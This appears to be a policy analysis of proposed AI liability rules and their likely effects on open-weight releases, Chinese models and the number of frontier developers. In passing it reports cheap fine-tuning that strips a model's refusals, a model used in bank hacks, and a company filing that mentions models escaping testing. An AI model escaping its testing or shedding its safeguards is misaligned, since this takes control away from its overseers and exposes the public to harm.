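The EU directive gives victims three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If someone substantially modifies the product, a new ten-year period begins for the modified version.

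The AI LEAD Act gives victims four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Its summary mentions no final deadline counted from a model's release, so a claim could arise 20 years after the model came out. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill sets no deadline, which leaves the matter to each state's existing law.

It is unclear whether the ARCH Act limits developers' liability for open-weight models to harm within five years of release. The clause on open weights has that limit, but a separate general clause makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no time limit. The bill does not specify how the two clauses interact.

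A publisher would argue that the specific rule should prevail over the general one, as courts often hold. Otherwise the drafters would have had little reason to mention five years. Victims would answer that the open-weight clause adds to the general rule by covering models that others derive from the original weights. On that reading, the five years limit only the additional liability, and a publisher remains liable for its own model indefinitely. The bill's definitions do not resolve the question, because the open-weight clause refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, while the general clause refers to a "frontier AI model".

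Even if the publisher's reading is right, the limit would end only strict liability under the Act. Victims could still sue for negligence or under ordinary product liability law. The 1994 aviation law was broader, barring most claims of any kind once the aircraft was 18 years old.

### Which developers the rules would cover

The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act set no minimum size for the developers they cover. Under the AI LEAD Act, a hobbyist who substantially modified a model and shared it would be a developer, as OpenAI would. The directive makes a small concession to software firms with few employees and modest sales. If a manufacturer builds such a firm's software into its product, the two can agree by contract that the manufacturer will not recover the damages it pays for a defect from the firm, though the injured person can still sue the firm.

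SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The ARCH Act uses the same threshold of operations, bracketed so that each state can change it, and also requires the company to have a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would cover a company that met either of the ARCH Act's conditions, so it could apply to the developer of a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

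A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the best-known open-weight models. Meta's technical report gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, less than half the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold, by a standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Frontier models have grown since then, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

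The ARCH Act also exempts accredited universities that are independent of every frontier developer in the chain and are not themselves one of those developers. The exemption would therefore protect a university that fine-tuned or hosted a company's model, but apparently not one that trained a frontier model itself.

### Safe harbours

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability in return for openness or outside checks. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors that result when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products at work. The protection would also block claims under state law, with exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work, according to the bill text reproduced on congress.wiki. In return, developers would have to meet disclosure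 rules, including publishing a model card, a technical description of the model, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

Open-weight publishers often release model cards already, so they might easily meet part of that condition. But the protection would help them only when the user is a professional. It would cover a case in which a radiologist relied on an open model and missed a tumour, but not one in which a chatbot advised patients directly or an attacker used the model.

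California's SB 813, a 2025 bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private organisations certify AI models under state supervision. The original version would have given developers of certified models some protection against suits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. A certificate, like an insurer's test, would not cover copies that third parties had fine-tuned.

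Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, goes much further. As introduced, it would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The ARCH Act defines a disaster in almost the same way, but in a state that adopted it, a publisher that had been careless but not reckless would be liable for all of the harm, rather than none of it as under the Illinois bill.

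### One accident under four rules

Suppose an American company spends $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and publishes the weights as part of its business. A stranger removes the safeguards for a few thousand dollars and uses the model to hack a dam's control system. Nobody dies, but the flood destroys private homes worth $2 billion. The stranger has no money, and the dam's operator did nothing wrong. Suppose also that the attack happens in the fourth year after release and that each of the four rules is in force where the homes stood.

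Under the EU directive, the homeowners would have to show that the model was defective when the company published it. They would argue that its safeguards were too easy to remove, and the company would reply that the stranger created the danger. If the homeowners won, the company would owe the full $2 billion, because the directive sets no cap and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the damage.

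Under SB 1047, the company would have remained responsible despite the stranger's cheap fine-tuning, and the flood would have counted as a critical harm. But California's attorney general, not the homeowners, would have brought the case, and would have had to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. For a first violation, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, which here is $20 million, or 1 per cent of the damage. The attorney general could also have asked the court for damages.

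The AI LEAD Act would let the homeowners sue both the company and the stranger as developers. They would again have to prove a defect or an inadequate warning. If they won against both, the company could have to pay the stranger's share of the damages too.

Under the ARCH Act, the homeowners would not need to prove any defect. The damage exceeds $1 billion, and a court would probably find the harm reasonably foreseeable because researchers have publicly shown how to remove safeguards. The company would owe the full $2 billion.

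If the same attack came in the sixth year, the result would change only under the ARCH Act. The EU's ten-year period would still be running, and neither SB 1047 nor the AI LEAD Act counts time from release. Under the ARCH Act, the company would owe nothing or $2 billion, depending on how a court reconciled the two clauses, though the homeowners could still sue it for negligence. If the flood had destroyed only $900 million worth of homes and had not seriously disrupted the dam, the company would not be strictly liable under that Act even in the fourth year.

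### The rules compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule and status | Standard of liability | Developer after fine-tuning | Published weights | Time limit | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive: applies from December 9, 2026 | Strict, if the product is defective | Original maker, plus anyone who substantially modifies the product and supplies it commercially | Free open-source software outside commercial activity excluded | 3 years from discovery; 10 years from sale, or 25 for slow injuries | None |
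| California SB 1047: vetoed 2024 | Reasonable care | Original developer, unless fine-tuning uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs over $10 million | Shutdown duty only for copies the developer controls | None counted from release | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| AI LEAD Act: introduced 2025 | Product liability | Original developer and anyone who substantially modifies the system | No special rule in the official summary | 4 years from discovery | None |
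| ARCH Act: model bill for states | Strict, for catastrophic harm | Frontier developers in the chain only | Liable for foreseeable harm for 5 years; later liability unclear | 6 years from discovery | 10²⁶ operations and a model capable of catastrophe |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act: model bill for states | Product liability, with added safety factors | Original developer, unless it proves an unforeseeable change caused the harm | Poor control and missing logs can count against the publisher | Left to state law | 10²⁶ operations or a dangerous general model |
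| Hawley–Murphy bill: introduced October 2026 | Recklessness | Designers and users each liable for their own recklessness | No special rule reported | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft, December 2026 | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | No rule reported | Government could block release | None reported | Frontier models |
| CLAIM Act: discussion draft, October 2026 | Easier suits by third parties over harm from agents | No rule reported | No special rule reported | None reported | None reported |
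| RISE Act: introduced 2025 | Immunity for errors in professional use, if the developer makes disclosures | No rule reported | No special rule reported | None reported | None reported |

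## Would liability deter open release?

None of these rules applied yet in early December 2026, and no developer is publicly known to have withheld a model's weights because of liability. Developers have given other reasons. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models. Techstrong IT attributes American firms' growing caution to commercial pressure and safety concerns.

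*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that since 2023, open-weight models and the developers publishing them have increased in number faster than their closed counterparts. Negligence law already applied to all these releases, so the existing risk of lawsuits has not stopped open release in general.

But that risk is still mostly theoretical, and vaccine makers tolerated theirs until the lawsuits multiplied. A company that did fear lawsuits would have good reason not to say so, because a plaintiff could quote the statement in court. "Safety concerns" can also include legal ones, since a model that might hurt people might also get its developer sued. Because there is so little direct evidence, any answer has to rest mainly on developers' incentives.

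### Why a victim might not collect

A victim first has to identify the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, an American company, sold a coding model called Composer 2 under its own name. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the public learned Anysphere had built it on a Moonshot AI model only after an independent developer discovered this. An anonymous attacker's model would usually be harder to identify, though not always. After someone broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026, public reports named a DeepSeek model as the one behind the attacker's hacking tool.

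Even then, a bank suing the publisher would normally have to show that the attack would have failed without that model. If three other free models could have done the same job, the publisher will argue that its release made no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount. Every publisher might then have a good defence while the total risk kept growing.

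The publisher will also blame the attacker or whoever removed the safeguards. That defence is weaker if the publisher could have foreseen the misuse, and the removal of safeguards is now easy to foresee. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

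In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, proposes a compromise. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. Similarly, a model's publisher would answer for its testing and its decision to release, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. The founder also mentions that in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Unlike a bar, which can see its customer, a publisher usually doesn't know who is downloading its model.

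Licence disclaimers are less of an obstacle to liability. Open licences commonly offer a model "as is" and reject all liability, which may stop a company that downloaded the model from suing over its own losses. But according to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. If a hospital uses the model, its patients never agreed to the licence, so it does not take away their claim.

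These obstacles can change the decision in the worked example. The solvent publisher gains $3 million a year from a release with expected harm of $5 million. Suppose victims have a 50 per cent chance of proving that the model caused their injuries and, if they succeed, a 40 per cent chance of persuading a court that the publisher should pay. They would collect 20 per cent of the time, so the publisher's expected liability would be $1 million, and it would publish. If it also expected to spend $2.5 million a year on lawyers, its costs would total $3.5 million and it would withhold the model. DuPont, which won every implant case that went to trial, left the market in much the same way. Letting judges dismiss weak claims early could therefore protect open release more than making those claims harder to win.

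### How different publishers might respond

The table gives publishers' likely responses to a rule that made them pay for foreseeable harm from modified copies but did not require insurance. These responses are predictions based on each publisher's incentives.

| Publisher | Main gain from publishing | What a victim could collect | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American company | Sales of chips, computing or other services | Full damages, except after the largest disasters | Publish smaller or older models and sell hosted access to the best |
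| Start-up | Customers, investors and reputation | Its assets and any insurance | Publish, perhaps after a delay |
| University or non-profit | Research, grants and public benefit | Anything from almost nothing to a large endowment | Publish small models and limit access to riskier ones |
| Chinese company | Users abroad, hosting income and state support | Little beyond any assets in the United States | Keep publishing |

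Liability could deter a large company from publishing a model even if the company could afford the damages, because it can sell hosted access instead. Suppose publishing the model would earn it $100 million a year through chip sales, and selling hosted access would earn it $90 million a year in fees. The company would do better to sell hosted access if publishing added more than $10 million a year to its expected liability, which is a tenth of what publishing would earn.

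Developers could also release only models behind the frontier, but a model can be behind on average and still be close in a dangerous skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release. On questions about practical biology that could help someone make a weapon, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek and Moonshot models that anyone could already download did about as well. In court, OpenAI could cite these results to argue that its release added little danger, while a plaintiff could cite them to show that OpenAI knew how capable the model was.

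A start-up with few assets has less to lose from a large judgment, so liability alone may not stop it from releasing weights. But a big customer might ask it to cover the customer's losses, and a company that bought it would often take on claims over the start-up's old models. A start-up hoping for either deal might sell hosted access first and publish the weights a few months later. By then it would know more about how people misuse the model, and attackers might have other models that were just as good. Compulsory insurance would be a much bigger obstacle to open release than liability alone.

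Universities and non-profits often earn nothing from publishing models, so even a small legal bill could deter them. Most of their models are far too small to meet the size thresholds in the catastrophe bills, so their main legal risk would come from ordinary negligence claims and from general product liability laws that have no minimum model size. A cautious university might share a risky model only with researchers who identified themselves, which would keep some of the scientific benefit.

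Chinese companies have several reasons to release open models, and American courts can do little about them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US government body, argues that widespread use of open models in factories and robotics could give China valuable data for improving them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, also mentions state support but doubts whether the companies' varied ways of making money will last. If the companies stop releasing open models, it will probably be for commercial or political reasons. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

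### Should openness bring immunity?

The law professor Bryan Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that a developer's liability should not depend on whether its model is open. He compares the case for special treatment to charitable immunity, an old rule that prevented people from suing charities for carelessness. Most American states have abandoned it. A hospital that treats poor patients for free still has to sterilise its instruments, and Choi thinks a developer that gives away a useful model must also take due care.

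In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) had already compared donated code with tainted food and blood donations. Under the common law, giving goods away did not change a donor's liability. Legislatures later created limited safe harbours. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food to charities in good faith unless they are grossly negligent. Nearly every state exempts blood suppliers from strict liability but still allows negligence claims.

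Choi makes a strong case against complete immunity, especially because many of the largest open-weight publishers are for-profit businesses. But the safe harbours suggest that legislators thought ordinary liability might discourage useful donations. Open-weight publishers face a similar problem if they must pay for harm but receive little of the benefit. The blood laws are a particularly close parallel, because blood banks once had no reliable way to detect hepatitis, just as publishers now have no safeguard that reliably survives fine-tuning. Strict liability would penalise both for a danger they could not remove, although either could still be careless.

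The comparison works less well for deliberate misuse, because tainted soup makes people ill by itself, while a downloaded model usually harms a hospital only when an attacker uses it to do so. Charity law does not settle how much of the damage an attacker causes the publisher should pay for.

Hong Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (2026) takes the opposite view from Choi and would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI, even though openness may increase misuse. The exemption would help some university projects but hardly affect the frontier, because most leading publishers are companies and their models are rarely fully open source.

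The AI Frontiers essay makes a more practical objection to liability. Many state proposals exempt cheap or small models, but the developer of an open model that passes the threshold faces uncertain liability, with no clear way to comply. What counts as reasonable care depends on unsettled standards and on customs that come mainly from closed developers. A closed developer can monitor and suspend its users, and a jury might wrongly conclude that every careful developer must do the same.

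The rule on missing logs in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill gives this argument some support, because it could penalise open release without preventing any harm. But courts do not have to adopt closed developers' customs as the standard. Kierans and colleagues note that American negligence law requires reasonable practice, which may differ from common practice. A court could ask whether a publisher of open weights had fine-tuned the model before release to see how dangerous others could make it. SB 1047's shutdown rule made a similar allowance.

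Some of the disadvantage is also justified. The essay accepts that restricting access measurably lowers risk for closed models. If two developers offer equally dangerous models and only one can stop an attacker, it is reasonable for the law to treat them differently. The essay replied in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is out of date, at least for hacking. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, nearly as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

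Choi asks for due care, and the essay would accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary, along with a written account of the decision. A publisher that did both would have good evidence of care. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen when a publisher tests its model properly, finds a serious danger that it cannot remove, and publishes anyway. The essay would generally allow publication unless the evidence of unacceptable risk is strong, but under a negligence rule like the one Choi defends, a jury could decide that publishing was careless.

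### How a definition of "open source" changes what developers release

If lawmakers exempt open models, they have to decide how open a model must be to qualify. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise the habit of calling AI either open or closed, when a developer can share some components and withhold others. They also point out that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power.

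Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine how a developer would respond to such a definition. In their model, a developer chooses how open to be on a scale from 0, which means no release, to 1, which means publishing everything with no restrictions. A second company then fine-tunes the model and shares the revenue with the developer. The law exempts models whose openness reaches a threshold *θ*, and imposes a cost *p* on the rest. In simplified form, the developer keeps its model closed and accepts the cost if

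*p* < *θ* × (*fees lost* + *cost of preparing an open release* − *reputation gained* − *hosting costs saved*)

where each amount in brackets is for a fully open model.

Suppose a closed model would bring in $100 million in fees and cost $10 million to host, while publishing everything would cost $10 million in preparation and bring $20 million in reputational benefits. On a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything published), the developer would earn $90 million at 0, $50 million at 0.5, and $18 million at 0.9. If the law requires openness of 0.5 and charges developers $50 million for models that fall short, the developer opens its model halfway, because staying closed would now earn it only $40 million. If the law instead requires 0.9, complying would earn only $18 million, so the developer keeps the model closed and pays the charge. The stricter requirement therefore results in a less open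 model.

A developer with a stronger model gives up more revenue by opening it. With fees of $500 million, the same developer would stay closed and pay the $50 million under either definition. Qiu and colleagues also find that if both the threshold and the cost are too high, the developer may not release the model at all. A well-chosen rule can make both companies better off when the model is weak, because the second company's improvements increase the revenue they share. For strong models, the rule mostly moves money from the developer to the firms that fine-tune its model.

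Existing definitions of open source vary. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act denies its open-source exemptions to products that make money, while Singapore's guidance expects developers to share everything needed to retrain the model. A liability exemption that required this much sharing would exclude most leading open-weight models, and their developers would probably give up the exemption rather than publish their data. If the exemption instead excluded products that make money, a start-up that charged large hosts a fee might have to drop the fee to keep its protection, leaving it with less money for testing.

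Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits safety risks and competition between several developers. It also treats openness as generally desirable. Lawmakers can therefore use it to help predict how developers will respond to an exemption, but they would still need to decide which AI models are safe enough to deserve one.

### The July 2026 letter

Liability barely came up in the largest public argument about restricting open weights. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American frontier models at much lower cost, and the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories and other measures against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) links these events to an industry letter defending open weights, dated July 24. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it,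 including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that publishers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that open weights increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers'. It warns that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas. The letter never mentions lawsuits, which suggests that its signatories were more worried about a ban. They also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on those models.

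Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. The company sells only closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that it had never sought a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he thought an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

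Compulsory testing would also affect liability. A publisher whose model passed could show a jury that it had met a public standard, which would reduce the uncertainty criticized in the AI Frontiers essay. If the model failed, the publisher would find it very hard to defend releasing it.

Amodei also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. Liability for users is limited in the same way, since it can make Airbnb choose its model more carefully but gives a criminal hiding abroad no reason to stop using open models.

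### Would use move abroad?

American liability rules could push users towards Chinese models because it is much harder to make Chinese publishers pay damages. A victim would first have to persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction over the publisher. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment, so a victim who wins may still receive nothing if the publisher has no property in the United States.

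The November 2026 House report shows how easily American companies can use these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families beyond trivial use. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so neither has a contract that would let it ask the developer to cover its losses.

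Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report. The best American open model was tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. The committees' chairmen were arguing for an American open-weight programme, so they had reason to emphasise the shortage of American models. Amazon also released Ergo eleven days after their report. Even so, most American businesses could find a capable Chinese substitute if American publishers withdrew.

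Companies could often switch models quickly. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of its other models almost immediately. It could therefore move quickly to a Chinese model if American ones disappeared, or move back if Chinese models became too risky.

Whether liability favours Chinese models depends on who has to pay when the publisher cannot. Suppose a hospital can choose between an American and a Chinese model, each expected to cause $1 million a year in harm to patients. If only publishers are liable, the American publisher has to charge for that risk or withdraw, while the Chinese publisher can ignore it. The Chinese model then seems $1 million a year cheaper, because the patients it harms go uncompensated. If the hospital must pay whenever the publisher cannot, as the AI LEAD Act proposes,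 that advantage disappears. The hospital might even prefer the American model, because a solvent publisher would share the cost of a mistake.

American companies that sell hosted access to Chinese models could also be sued. Many states protect innocent sellers from product liability, but make an exception when the victim cannot sue the manufacturer. Hosts might respond by testing Chinese models themselves, charging more for them or dropping them. Businesses could still download the weights directly, but they would bear more of the risk themselves.

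Cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would ignore security and safety to lower their upfront costs. Liability for users and hosts could also correct this problem, because a company that expected to pay for a hidden flaw would have to count it as part of the model's price. The House committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers judge that risk and help victims find out which model caused their injury.

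Liability would not stop foreign publishers from supplying attackers with models. If an American publisher withheld a model when an equally capable Chinese one was already available, attackers would lose almost nothing. If the American model would have been the first open one with a dangerous ability, withholding it could delay attackers until someone else released an equivalent, perhaps a few months later, but the publisher would give up whatever it stood to gain from the release.

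## Would liability leave fewer frontier developers?

A company that withholds its weights can still sell access to its model, and it remains a frontier developer as long as it keeps training new ones. The price of computing already keeps nearly every company from becoming a frontier developer. Liability would reduce the number of frontier developers if it added noticeably to developers' expenses, or if it were much more expensive for some developers than for others.

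### What it costs to compete

Anthropic's costs are unusually well documented because it filed a prospectus for its planned stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of the year. It spent another $2.4 billion serving customers, and its revenue was $16.28 billion. It has also committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and with chip leases its commitments total as much as $750 billion. It would owe much of this money even if its customers left.

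In 2025, OpenAI reportedly had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Newcomers also need staff and data, and *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) lists competition for talent and a growing scarcity of good training data among the barriers to entry. It adds that a small developer with an excellent specialised model may struggle to find customers because most people use one assistant for everything.

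Single training runs have cost far less than these totals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported about $5.6 million for the base model behind R1, excluding earlier research and experiments, though some analysts doubt its figures. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third on an Artificial Analysis index, when the company's recurring revenue was about $300 million a year. A challenger can therefore get close to the frontier while being much smaller than Anthropic. Selling the result is harder, and within days Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

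### Liability beside the computing bill

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. That is about what the company spent on research computing every four weeks in early 2026. It could also survive a much bigger loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, so the $5 billion accident from the worked example would use up less than 4 per cent of it.

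The table compares possible yearly costs with Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its rate for the first half of 2026, and with a challenger's yearly revenue of $300 million. The insurance premiums are based on the same assumption as before, that insurers can't tell safer models from more dangerous ones and so charge everyone the average. The legal bill is illustrative.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of the challenger's revenue |
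|---|---|---|---|
| Expected liability, 1-in-1,000 risk | $5 million | 0.02% | 1.7% |
| Expected liability, 1-in-50 risk | $100 million | 0.3% | 33% |
| Insurance for $1 billion | $10.5 million | 0.03% | 3.5% |
| Insurance for $10 billion | $105 million | 0.3% | 35% |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | $20 million | 0.06% | 7% |

None of these costs would make Anthropic consider leaving, but several could matter a great deal to the challenger. Liability is therefore more likely to drive out companies just below the frontier than those leading it. Without challengers, the number of frontier developers will eventually fall too.

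Comparing the premium with revenue overstates the challenger's difficulty, though, because young AI companies rely largely on investors' money. Moonshot was seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, and a premium of $105 million is 0.35 per cent of that. Investors might readily pay it if they expected the company to become a leader. They would probably worry more about an uninsured judgment large enough to bankrupt the company.

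The table also leaves out the worst disasters. A loss of $200 billion would exceed even Anthropic's cash.

### Who bears liability most easily

Many legal costs do not grow with sales. A developer needs roughly the same legal advice, safety documents and outside testing for a model with ten thousand customers as for one with ten million, so a large company spreads the cost over far more revenue. It can also self-insure, paying for accidents out of its own money. A smaller company must either risk bankruptcy or buy insurance at a price that includes whatever the insurer adds for uncertainty.

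Safe harbours can also favour large companies by giving them legal protection in return for steps they already take or plan to take. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company even if its rivals don't. If a safe harbour required embedded evaluators, Anthropic could qualify by doing what it already plans to do, while a smaller developer would have to find room and money for the evaluators. California already makes large developers publish safety plans, so they could meet much of a condition like the reporting rule in the Illinois bill at little extra cost.

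But large developers also attract more claims, because they have more users, so more things go wrong, and because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. In *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, Almazora (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, possible liability for its AI agents, and models that had escaped from testing. Sellers adds that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. A small rival with an equally dangerous model may never attract this much attention. If it is judgment-proof, it also has an advantage over any company that would have to pay in full.

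Size thresholds also protect smaller developers, but they do little for a company trying to reach the frontier. The ARCH Act's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, which would cost about $100 million at the computing prices assumed in the dam example. Strict liability for catastrophes applies in full as soon as a company crosses the threshold. If the yearly risk of the $5 billion accident is 1 in 1,000, this adds $5 million a year in expected liability, which is small compared with the cost of the training run. If the risk is 1 in 50, it adds $100 million a year, as much as the run itself. Some companies would probably stay just under the threshold and try to get more out of less computing.

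Liability should favour the largest developers if most of its cost comes from lawyers, compliance and insurance, but smaller developers may have the advantage if most of it comes from damages that developers actually pay.

### Contracts that move the risk

A developer can also use contracts to pass liability to its business customers, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a bank uses a developer's AI agent, the agent destroys the records of an unrelated company, and a court orders the developer to pay that company $50 million. If the bank has indemnified the developer, the bank must repay the $50 million. The injured company signed nothing, so the contract does not affect its right to sue. If the customer is instead a start-up with $2 million, the developer can recover at most $2 million.

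Indemnities from customers are worth most to developers with solvent customers and strong bargaining positions. A leading developer can refuse to change its standard terms for many customers, while a newcomer trying to win its first bank as a customer may have to indemnify the bank. Contracts can therefore move risk from large developers to their customers and add to the risk that small developers bear.

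Even the leading developers cannot pass on all of their liability. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes the company's warning that the liability limits in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what its agents do. Courts have not settled when an agent's actions legally bind the customer. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

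The ARCH Act would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, argues that developers push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The ban would remove one of the leading developers' advantages, since developers below the threshold could still ask for indemnities. The leaders would probably respond by raising prices or refusing risky uses.

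The argument for a ban is weaker when the customer is better placed than the developer to prevent the accident. If a hospital connects a model to its drug pumps, the hospital is best placed to have a pharmacist check each dose. Having to indemnify the developer would give the hospital another reason to pay for that check. Without an indemnity, the developer could still require the check in its contract, and injured patients could still sue a careless hospital for negligence.

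The ban would have little effect on the number of developers, because the ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes and few customers could pay an indemnity that large.

### How open models limit the leaders

A rule that deterred open release could strengthen the leading developers by removing low-priced competition, even if it drove out no closed developers. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so competition between hosts keeps its price near the cost of running it. When DeepSeek released its open model R1, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

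Taboga also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many developers' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Open models reached some 90 per cent of closed models' performance, but customers still sent roughly 80 per cent of their tokens to closed models. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had only 23 per cent of the traffic, though their total use had grown nearly fortyfold since January 2025. The two shares are not directly comparable. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the market as a whole has probably shifted less.

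Open models also give new companies a base to build on. The model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Very few of their developers will train a frontier model. But a start-up can use an open model to win customers before paying to train its own, which is much easier than raising billions before it has sold anything.

American liability would not remove Chinese open models, so most of this pressure on prices would remain. The main exception is customers who need a supplier they can hold responsible. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and governments often need audits, documented handling of their data, and an indemnity from a company they can sue. Model weights alone provide none of these, but an American company that publishes or hosts an open model could. If liability led such companies to withdraw,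 these customers would have to buy from closed developers, which could then charge them more.

Heavier liability also raises the value of a supplier's promise to pay. A hospital has good reason to prefer a promise from a company with $131 billion in cash to the same promise from a start-up. Insurance could reduce the start-up's disadvantage, because the hospital could then rely partly on the insurer's money.

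### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices provide some evidence of which companies a strong open model hurts. Taboga compared prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had announced it would publish Kimi K3's weights.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
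| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
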